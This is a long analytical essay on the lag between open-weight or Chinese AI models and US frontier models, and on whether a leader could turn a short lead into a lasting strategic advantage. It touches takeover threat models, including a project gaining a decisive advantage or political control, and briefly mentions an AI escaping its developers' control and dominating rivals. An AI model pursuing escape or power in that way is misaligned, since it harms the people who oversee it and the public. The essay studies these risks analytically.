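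Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. Extending the trend line, he forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026, the day that Raschka published. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, didn't take the date very seriously. When he repeated the exercise on all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis provided, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately.

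On the projected date, no open-weight model had matched the best closed one, and the lag on Raschka's index was about three months. The straight-line projection was always doubtful, because the lag falls only while followers climb through each level faster than the leaders did. The 18-measure average has a different problem, which is that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 12 of the 14 individual tests in that average as legacy evaluations.

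Other groups mostly find longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's own estimates. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports one from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports another from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro against American ones.

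| Date | Comparison | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Open behind closed | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | Tests in five fields | 8 months | CAISI |
| Mid-2026 | Open behind closed | Hacking skills | 4–7 months | The Decoder, on UK AISI |
| Sept 2026 | Open behind closed | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla |
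| Sept 2026 | Open behind closed | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Oct 2026 | Open behind closed | Epoch's index of hacking skills | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

These measures mostly leave out the strongest models, because laboratories don't release everything they have. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given to selected partners to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A model can therefore matter a lot before it counts in a public ranking.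 Followers also hold models back, but usually not for long. For example, Artificial Analysis had already scored Kimi K3.1 Pro a week before its weights came out.

### Where the 3 per cent figure comes from

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that America's lead over China in AI had shrunk to about 3 per cent. The figure comes from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who compared scores on LiveBench, a public ranking of models by how well they handle questions, puzzles and tasks. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the higher score.

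So the 3 per cent figure compares one pair of models on one set of questions. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and Lea warned that such rankings change. Still, the gap has fallen sharply. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Lea's figure was 15 per cent earlier in the year and 9 per cent in May, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives 6 per cent for June.

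Other estimates of the gap between the two countries differ widely. China Daily also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March, when Lea's figure was probably between 9 and 15. On the Intelligence Index in late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to the leader's 58, a gap of 21 per cent by Lea's method.

Kimi K3's reception in July shows how much the choice of test matters. The day after Moonshot announced it, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that people see). But scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted only 12 wins over Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself had published.

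A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the American models completed 28.5. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get from them.

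### Why the measures disagree

A test with a maximum score can make a steady lead look as if it is shrinking. Suppose two developers' odds of answering a question correctly both triple every six months, and one developer is always six months behind. When the leader scores 75 per cent, the follower scores 50. Six months later they score 90 and 75, then 96 and 90, then 99 and 96. The gap has fallen from 25 points to less than 3, but the follower is still six months behind and has a third of the leader's odds.

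CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 show this effect, along with at least one other:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
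| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

Scores on the mathematics tests are close to the maximum, so these tests can't separate the two models by much. That doesn't explain the small gaps on FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, where even GPT-5.5 scores only about 80 per cent. DeepSeek's model did relatively well on benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported itself and badly on three that it hadn't, two of which are not public. This could mean that DeepSeek had prepared for the well-known tests, or that it reported the ones where its model happened to be strong. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about two months behind, while CAISI's estimate is eight months.

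CAISI avoids the problem of saturated tests by putting the models on a scale of odds. On that scale GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, so its odds of solving a given task are more than twelve times as high. The choice of scale also affects how trends look. The forum post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* finds that the lag seems to collapse in 2026 on the raw Intelligence Index, but not on Epoch's odds-based index.

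CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, so it is not a neutral party. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race according to a US* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's report with independent measurements that show a roughly constant one. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results.

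A ceiling on test scores doesn't explain the LiveBench figure as easily, because the top score there is only 83.4. If the leader had also scored 83.4 when the gap was 15 per cent, the best Chinese model would have scored about 71, and the leader's odds of a right answer would have been about twice the Chinese model's. They are now 1.2 times as high. If the leader's odds had stayed twice as high, the gap would have shrunk to 3 per cent only once the leader was scoring about 97. Unless the practical maximum on LiveBench is well below 100, Chinese models really have caught up on the kind of question it contains.

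Trailing developers may have caught up on a kind of question that no longer separates the best models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that each benchmark is useful for only one era. People design a test to tell current models apart, developers improve until their models score near the maximum, and then everyone moves on to a harder test. Cloutier and colleagues count three eras so far, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools). In each era, a leading laboratory jumped ahead with a new method and the others learned to copy it. The gap therefore opens and closes in cycles, and a single trend line through all three eras is misleading.

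In September, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because the test was saturated. In October it replaced several more tests with harder and more private ones, which widened the open-weight gap from 3 points to 12.

Cloutier and colleagues also found that open-weight models have matched each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. This is evidence that they are catching up faster, but it rests on three eras and on the analysts' choice of models. It also measures only the time taken to match an era's first closed model, which the leaders have usually surpassed by then.

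### How followers keep up

The followers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and examines how developers could stay close despite spending so much less.

Followers can rebuild a method from published information, sometimes very little of it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Just knowing that such a model was possible probably helped them. These cases are good evidence that ideas spread, but Epoch AI doubts that this spread makes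 up for a tenfold disadvantage, because the leaders can read their followers' papers too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. That is close to the lag that Raschka found, though this may be a coincidence.

Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Some have moved from OpenAI to its much smaller French rival Mistral AI. Nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes to convergence, and it probably doesn't favour the followers overall. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

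The best-supported way to catch up cheaply is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek used its own R1 to train smaller models this way. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while the distilled models scored 72.6 with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 with 7 billion and 28.9 with 1.5 billion. About four billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed by a factor of several, but less than ten.

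Whether Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale is disputed. Anthropic claims that they have stayed close through "large-scale distillation attacks" and loopholes in American export controls. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, since it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, but it can also see who is using its models and how. The Chinese report on Lea's figure calls such accusations groundless.

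Distillation would help explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at building websites. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a rival could collect plenty of good website code from them but few good attacks. The Decoder also suggests this explanation, though Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking.

There is much less public evidence of outright theft. ChinaTechNews reports that American officials have floated sanctions over "alleged model theft", but the detailed accusations are about distillation, which needs only ordinary access to a model. A copy made from stolen weights should match the original about equally well on every test, but the results of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are uneven. This is evidence only against direct copying, since a thief could also steal training methods or use a stolen model to train a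 different one.

Catching up also gets cheaper with time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Training also takes less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with little more than a quarter of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 still scored higher on the Capabilities Index, at 148 to GPT-4's 126. Better methods probably account for most of this saving, so it overlaps with copying. Lower costs help the leaders too, and they are spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year.

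### A ceiling or copying?

Followers that reach the leader's old level could be nearing a ceiling or copying the leader. One clue is how many months they lag behind. In the growth models, this lag stays the same near a ceiling, even as the capability gap closes. Copying can shorten the lag while the leader is still improving quickly, because a follower that knows what works can improve faster than the leader did. But the clearest sign of a ceiling is still that the leader's progress slows on a scale that still has room for higher scores.

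By this test, there is no sign of a general ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. More recently, METR assessed Anthropic from the inside, including its unreleased models. According to the website Globaia, METR concluded in November 2026 that progress there had about doubled, though it conceded that the public has to take much of this on trust. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is also consistent with this.

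The furniture test is a small example of the same pattern. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. The open-weight models were clearly improving, but the leading models were improving too.

Some individual tasks have a ceiling, and rivals become equal when they reach it. In CAISI's table, both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics competitions, and no model can do better than answering every question correctly. The ceiling argument predicts this kind of equality, but so far it is limited to tasks that developers have largely solved.

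The evidence is mixed on whether the lag in months has been shrinking, as it could with better copying. UK AISI estimated the lag in hacking at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight models lagged by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in the first months of 2026, which is probably no real change.

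A constant lag doesn't prove copying either. Two developers who never learned from each other could stay a fixed distance apart if their resources grew at the same rate. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the capability gap between the United States and China has been stable because the gap in computing power has been stable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some support to copying as the explanation, because every model that has led it since 2023 has been American. If Chinese developers were reaching a ceiling independently, they should have led at least occasionally, as each of the American companies has. But Stanford's AI Index found that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025, so this evidence depends on Epoch's choice of tests.

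The next few years may provide better evidence for choosing between these explanations. If American developers' computing power keeps growing faster than their Chinese rivals', and the lag grows too, resources were what mattered. If the lag stays at a few months anyway, copying is the more likely reason. If followers fall further behind once leaders withhold their best models or block distillation, they probably depended on copying.

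## Could a leader make a temporary lead permanent before rivals catch up?

A leader that wants to keep its lead has to turn better AI into something rivals can't undo, and it has to finish before their AI is good enough to stop it. The condition is:

time lead > conversion time

The conversion time runs from when the leader's AI is good enough to begin making its lead permanent until the result would survive rivals catching up. If the nearest rival is six months behind, it catches up in time to interfere with a conversion that takes nine months, but not one that takes three. A rival might be able to interfere using AI somewhat worse than the leader's, in which case the leader has less time than its full lead.

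Rivals now lag the leader by about three to eight months, so a leader would probably have only months to make its lead permanent, unless its unreleased models are much further ahead.

### Which routes need new construction?

Industrial growth is probably the slowest route. The full RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma, gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. AI and robots may shorten these times, but today even the quickest data centre takes 15 months to build, nearly twice the length of an eight-month lead. Expanding the energy supply also requires construction.

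Taking control of existing chips and energy can be much faster. A leader could buy up several years' supply in advance, or its government could block exports to rivals. But rivals can build their own supply, as Huawei is doing, so this may only delay them.

AI could design a new weapon quickly, but somebody still has to make it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed fairly slowly, so they see reason to doubt that AI will soon speed up manufacturing enough for a leader to dominate. To dominate without enough conventional weapons, a leader might need a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

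A leader could sabotage its rivals by hacking, which needs no factories. This could also help with the slower routes, since setting a rival back by a year adds a year to the leader's time lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, discussing attacks on a leader, point out that very few cyberattacks have had a large impact, even in wars between countries with strong hackers. A well-funded AI project could also use its own AI to find and fix its security flaws. A leader attacking its rivals would face the same problems.

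Faster AI research needs no construction either, if the leader can do it on the chips it already has. It widens the capability gap and could speed up every other route to a permanent lead, but better AI does not make the lead permanent by itself, because rivals can eventually build it too.

The quick routes mostly just prolong the lead, while most routes to a lasting material advantage require construction. The main exception would be an attack that disarmed rivals so thoroughly that they could never recover.

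### How short a lead could be enough?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could make a lead of 0.3 to 3 years permanent, even if AI progress was gradual and many projects contributed to it. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

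Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the whole world of around 1910, which would give it about a 90 per cent chance of winning. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, so the great powers kept each other in check. But if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

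He also answered the objection that no single project could out-innovate the rest of the world. Suppose every project can use all public ideas, plus any it has discovered and kept secret. The project with the most secret ideas is then ahead of every other project, even if the others together discover far more. Knowing more also helps it discover more, so its lead grows.

To make its lead permanent, the leader has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly as research sped up, because they depend on people and institutions that would not change as fast. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thought whole economies leak much more than AI projects do. He also expected investors or governments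 to fund a leading project for years without making it sell its discoveries.

Kokotajlo's historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because it compares power, while a project that hoards ideas is ahead mainly in knowledge. The Germany he imagines sending back to 1910 has all its factories, aircraft and trained soldiers. A country with only the designs would have needed years to build the weapons.

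His scenario also seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. The leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he says is like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would be like 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years his argument needs.

### The flaw Kokotajlo found

A few months later, Kokotajlo described a more serious problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

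He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the same fixed delay as in the earlier growth models.

Now suppose that only 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and the other 90 per cent are public. It is as if a strong wind provided most of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The following numbers, which are not Kokotajlo's, show how much this matters:

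1. The leader gains 100 ideas a year, 10 from its own research and 90 from public sources. To favour the leader, assume that its rival discovers nothing and gains only the 90 public ideas.
2. The leader is 270 ideas ahead. The rival needs 270 / 90 = 3 years to reach the leader's current level, so the time lead is three years.
3. Research everywhere becomes ten times faster. The rival now gains 900 ideas a year, so the time lead falls to 270 / 900 = 0.3 years, or less than four months.
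4. The leader adds 100 private ideas a year. After a year it is 370 ideas ahead, but its time lead is still only about five months.

To regain a three-year lead, the leader would have to be 2,700 ideas ahead, which would take about 24 years. Kokotajlo likewise says that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

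One reader asked whether the lead in ideas might be what matters for taking over the world, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". In this example, measuring the lead in ideas instead of years makes no difference. The leader would have needed a 30-year lead at the old pace and needs a three-year lead at the new pace, both of which equal 2,700 ideas. It has 270, a tenth of what it needs by either measure.

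The result depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress is private. If 30 per cent of its new ideas came from its own research, it could get back to a three-year lead in about six years instead of 24. Both figures are probably too high, because they ignore how knowing more speeds up a leader's progress.

Kokotajlo came to think that widely shared progress works strongly against any project gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which he called close to the opposite of his original conclusion. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if a project could keep it, and that such leads were fairly common. He also thought one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The company might gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism,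 so it wouldn't have to win a war against the United States.

### When a lead pays for its own growth

A leader might also make its lead permanent through ordinary economic growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses its title phrase to mean that an early lead keeps growing by itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. This advantage is less than world domination, and Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer country could turn its wealth into military or political control.

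In the model, better AI is useful in more of the economy, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI further. Wider use also raises income, which can pay for more chips, and more chips allow even wider use. Meanwhile, the follower copies and invests, which shrinks the gaps.

Leave out the chips for now. With each gap measured as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, the model comes down to two equations:

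growth of capability gap = b × deployment gap − f × capability gap

growth of deployment gap = p × capability gap − g × deployment gap

Here b is how much wider use improves the AI, and p is how much better AI widens its use. The rates at which the two gaps would fade on their own are f and g. If the capability gap stayed at 1, the deployment gap would settle at p/g. This would add b × p/g to the growth of the capability gap, while fading would subtract f. The lead therefore sustains itself if:

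b × p > f × g

In one of the report's examples, f and g are both 0.2 a year, so each gap alone would shrink by nearly a fifth annually. But b and p are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is far more than the product of f and g, 0.04, so the lead grows. In another example, called a "scaling wall", f and g are 0.25, b is 0.05 and p is 0.1. The loop is much too weak to sustain the lead, and the two sides return to equality.

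When a shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI, the lead can still grow if enough of the extra income goes into chips. If better AI directly speeds up AI research, f can become negative. The capability gap then causes itself to widen further, and the condition holds regardless of the other values.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. After 20 years, the gap was shrinking in about 21 per cent of them and growing in the rest. In about half of all runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's. At 100 times, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in chips would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

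These percentages are very weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is. Each simulation used a rate at which the capability gap reinforces itself or fades. That rate was drawn from a range in which five eighths of the values made the gap self-reinforcing, so most runs were bound to diverge. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a self-reinforcing rate. The top of the range also rests partly on an assumption that a quarter of the extra speed from automated research would stay with the leader.

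Lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 barely changed the share of runs in which the gap faded, but it raised the share that reached a hundredfold gap from 42 to 60 per cent. In this model, the strength of the loop determines whether a lead grows, and a longer head start mostly makes a growing lead larger.

A leader with a three-month lead may not need to secure a permanent advantage within those three months, as long as each gain gives it more time for the next. It would still need a lot of time. Even when advances in AI sped up AI research, the income gap took an average of about ten years to reach a hundredfold, and longer otherwise.

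The follower can also respond by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. In some simulations, it began doing so once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-feeding research, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. The model leaves out alliances and assumes that AI stays under human control, so the real range of outcomes is wider than these results suggest.

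### Small steps and stolen models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead in capability would be enough. They imagine AI passing through a series of capability levels, where AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29. No single step has to be decisive, so the leader may need to be many levels ahead.

This is a reasonable objection to the idea that whoever builds some particular system first will win. But it doesn't rule out thresholds of the kind Yudkowsky described, or establish how many levels ahead a leader would be. A six-month lead is six levels if AI advances one level a month, and 26 if it advances one level a week.

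Rivals could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which a developer at level 5 can keep out the best-funded operations of powerful states. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 and could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. If so, a leader may be unable to stop a determined government from taking its model weights.

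Someone who steals the leader's model still needs the skill and the chips to use it, and the copy becomes outdated as the leader keeps improving. If the leader's model were already at the ceiling, the copy would never become outdated, so one successful theft could permanently give both sides equally capable models. It wouldn't give the thief the leader's chips, factories or income.

### Is AI research already compounding?

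The best reply to the argument from small steps is that AI may speed up AI research so much that a short lead becomes a very large one. Some recent evidence supports this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results, a skill they call experimental research taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn created eight open-ended AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. For each attempt, a model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

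They then measured how much computing each model needed to reach a given score. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

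The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. At that rate, a developer six months ahead would have AI that needed only a quarter as much computing time to get the same result from its experiments, as if its chips were four times as fast. If the leader kept such AI to itself, more of its progress would be private, which Kokotajlo's original argument depended on.

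Newer models match the experts much sooner, but the best result a model can reach with the full 40 hours has not improved any faster. Performance by that measure has doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. A leader trying to build something its rivals can't match would need better final results as well as time savings.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the AI models' final submissions for new ideas. None contained a component that wasn't already in the research literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the lack of new ideas may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The tasks were also deliberately easy to check. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, both models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

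The test also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. This choice is hard to grade because good researchers disagree about it. Anthropic built a separate test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that human researchers agree with its answers 77 per cent of the time.

TasteVal is good evidence that AI is becoming much more useful for a part of AI research, but weaker evidence that a leader could use this to keep rivals from catching up. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that improvements in research taste alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, though they call this a naive extrapolation. The forecast also concerns the overall pace of AI progress, not how unequally developers would share it. The models they tested were available to customers, so a rival could often use the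 same AI for its own research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the argument from compounding research differently. They think very rapid progress would make developers more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no company or country would hold the decisive advantage. This is a good reason for a leader not to count on winning, but it should do little to reassure rivals, since an AI that escaped control might dominate them too.

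### What would a ceiling change?

A shared ceiling would stop the leader from improving its AI, but the leader would keep any chips, factories or territory it had already gained. If it had used its lead to disarm its rivals, they wouldn't get their weapons back by catching up in AI.

Economic advantages might fade, though. The RAND model has no fixed ceiling, and its "scaling wall" example simply assumes that the gaps in capability, deployment and hardware all shrink quickly. But its equations can show what happens if a ceiling closes only the capability gap. Suppose that chips limit how widely both sides use AI and that other investment adjusts quickly. Then:

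growth of hardware gap = (m − k) × hardware gap

m is how strongly extra income increases investment in chips, and k is how fast the follower would otherwise close the gap. If both are in the middle of the report's ranges, the logarithm of the leader's hardware advantage shrinks by about 17 per cent a year, so a hundredfold advantage would fall to tenfold in just under four years and to about threefold in seven and a half. At the values in those ranges most favourable to the leader, m equals k and the advantage never shrinks.

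In this model, being richer is not enough to keep the leader's hardware advantage growing once its AI is no longer better. The follower recovers because it can still buy or build chips. A leader that controlled the factories, energy or land its rivals needed could prevent this recovery, and its advantage could then last long after everyone had equally good AI.

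## Would near-equal AI powers deter one another?

If several rivals have AI at or very near the ceiling and none expects to pull ahead again, the result is the multipolar outcome that the ceiling argument predicts, but it might not be peaceful. Two gunfighters with identical pistols are equally strong, but the first to shoot still wins. They have much less reason to shoot if each is sure that the other could fire back.

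Peace between equals depends largely on whether each side could still retaliate after an attack, and on whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending. Equal AI capability doesn't determine either, and the answers differ for nuclear weapons, hacking and disease.

### Attack and defence

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis described two advantages an attacker can have. An attack may cost less than the defence against it, or moving first may bring a benefit. He argued that countries feel more threatened by each other when attacking is easier. A country that arms itself for safety then makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

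Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the cost advantage changes when both sides invest more. They found that in several kinds of conflict, rising investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their models is of a ground invasion along a front with ten possible points of attack. Each side can fit at most one unit of force at a point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force there to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point, and 0.8 units of the attacking force get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at each point and nothing gets through.

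The defender benefits in the end because the front has a limited length, so a large enough defending force leaves no gaps. Rivals at a high ceiling could probably run AI systems and build weapons in huge numbers, which would put them towards the safer end of this model. Settled parity might therefore be safer than the climb towards it. But the model covers only one kind of weapon, and a new kind could open new gaps.

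A shift towards defence may not help straight away. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that countries are worst off when the attacker has a moderate advantage. They then need large armies to deter attacks, and any wars are large too. A very strong advantage for the attacker makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker. If AI at first made attack very easy and only gradually favoured defence, countries could become worse off before they became better off.

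Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology usually shifts the balance between offense and defense much, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict has no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. That seems right, since a weapon that made attack much easier might cause no deaths if everyone was too frightened to use it.

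### What would it take to remove nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons are the most important case, because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. The country has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it too dangerous. He thinks this would be true even for an invader with far better AI.

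This protection lasts only while enough weapons would survive an attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways to remove it. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the systems that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles fired in reply.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. The submarine's owner could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

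Specialists disagree about how vulnerable new technology will make nuclear forces. Gottemoeller (2021) argued that widespread sensors and the analysis of huge amounts of data were making even submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that the same technologies could also help nuclear forces deceive an attacker and keep communicating. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of sonar data offered a real, though gradual, improvement in detecting submarines. Winter-Levy also cites Stefanick (2025), who expects in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines will remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

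Those conclusions could become outdated quickly if AI speeds up research. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. But rivals with equal AI would also have made a century's worth of progress in hiding submarines, and nobody knows whether hiding or sensing would gain more.

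The attacker's main difficulty in a disarming strike is that it has to find and destroy everything. The defender had a similar disadvantage in the Blotto variant described earlier, where it had to protect every target. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, it sinks all ten only about 60 per cent of the time, and a single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. At 99 per cent each, about one attempt in ten would still leave a survivor. The chances might not be independent, since one breakthrough in sensing could expose the whole fleet, but the attacker couldn't rehearse the strike to find out.

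Missile launchers that move by road, which Russia and China use, are probably easier targets. The United States has more satellite and other data than its analysts can process, and AI could use this data to narrow the search. Some countermeasures are cheap, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster, and none of these requires AI as good as the attacker's.

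### Could AI stop the missiles instead?

An attacker that missed some weapons might hope to shoot down whatever they launched. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for missile defence. If the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, and each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its target, then on average:

missiles that get through = A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

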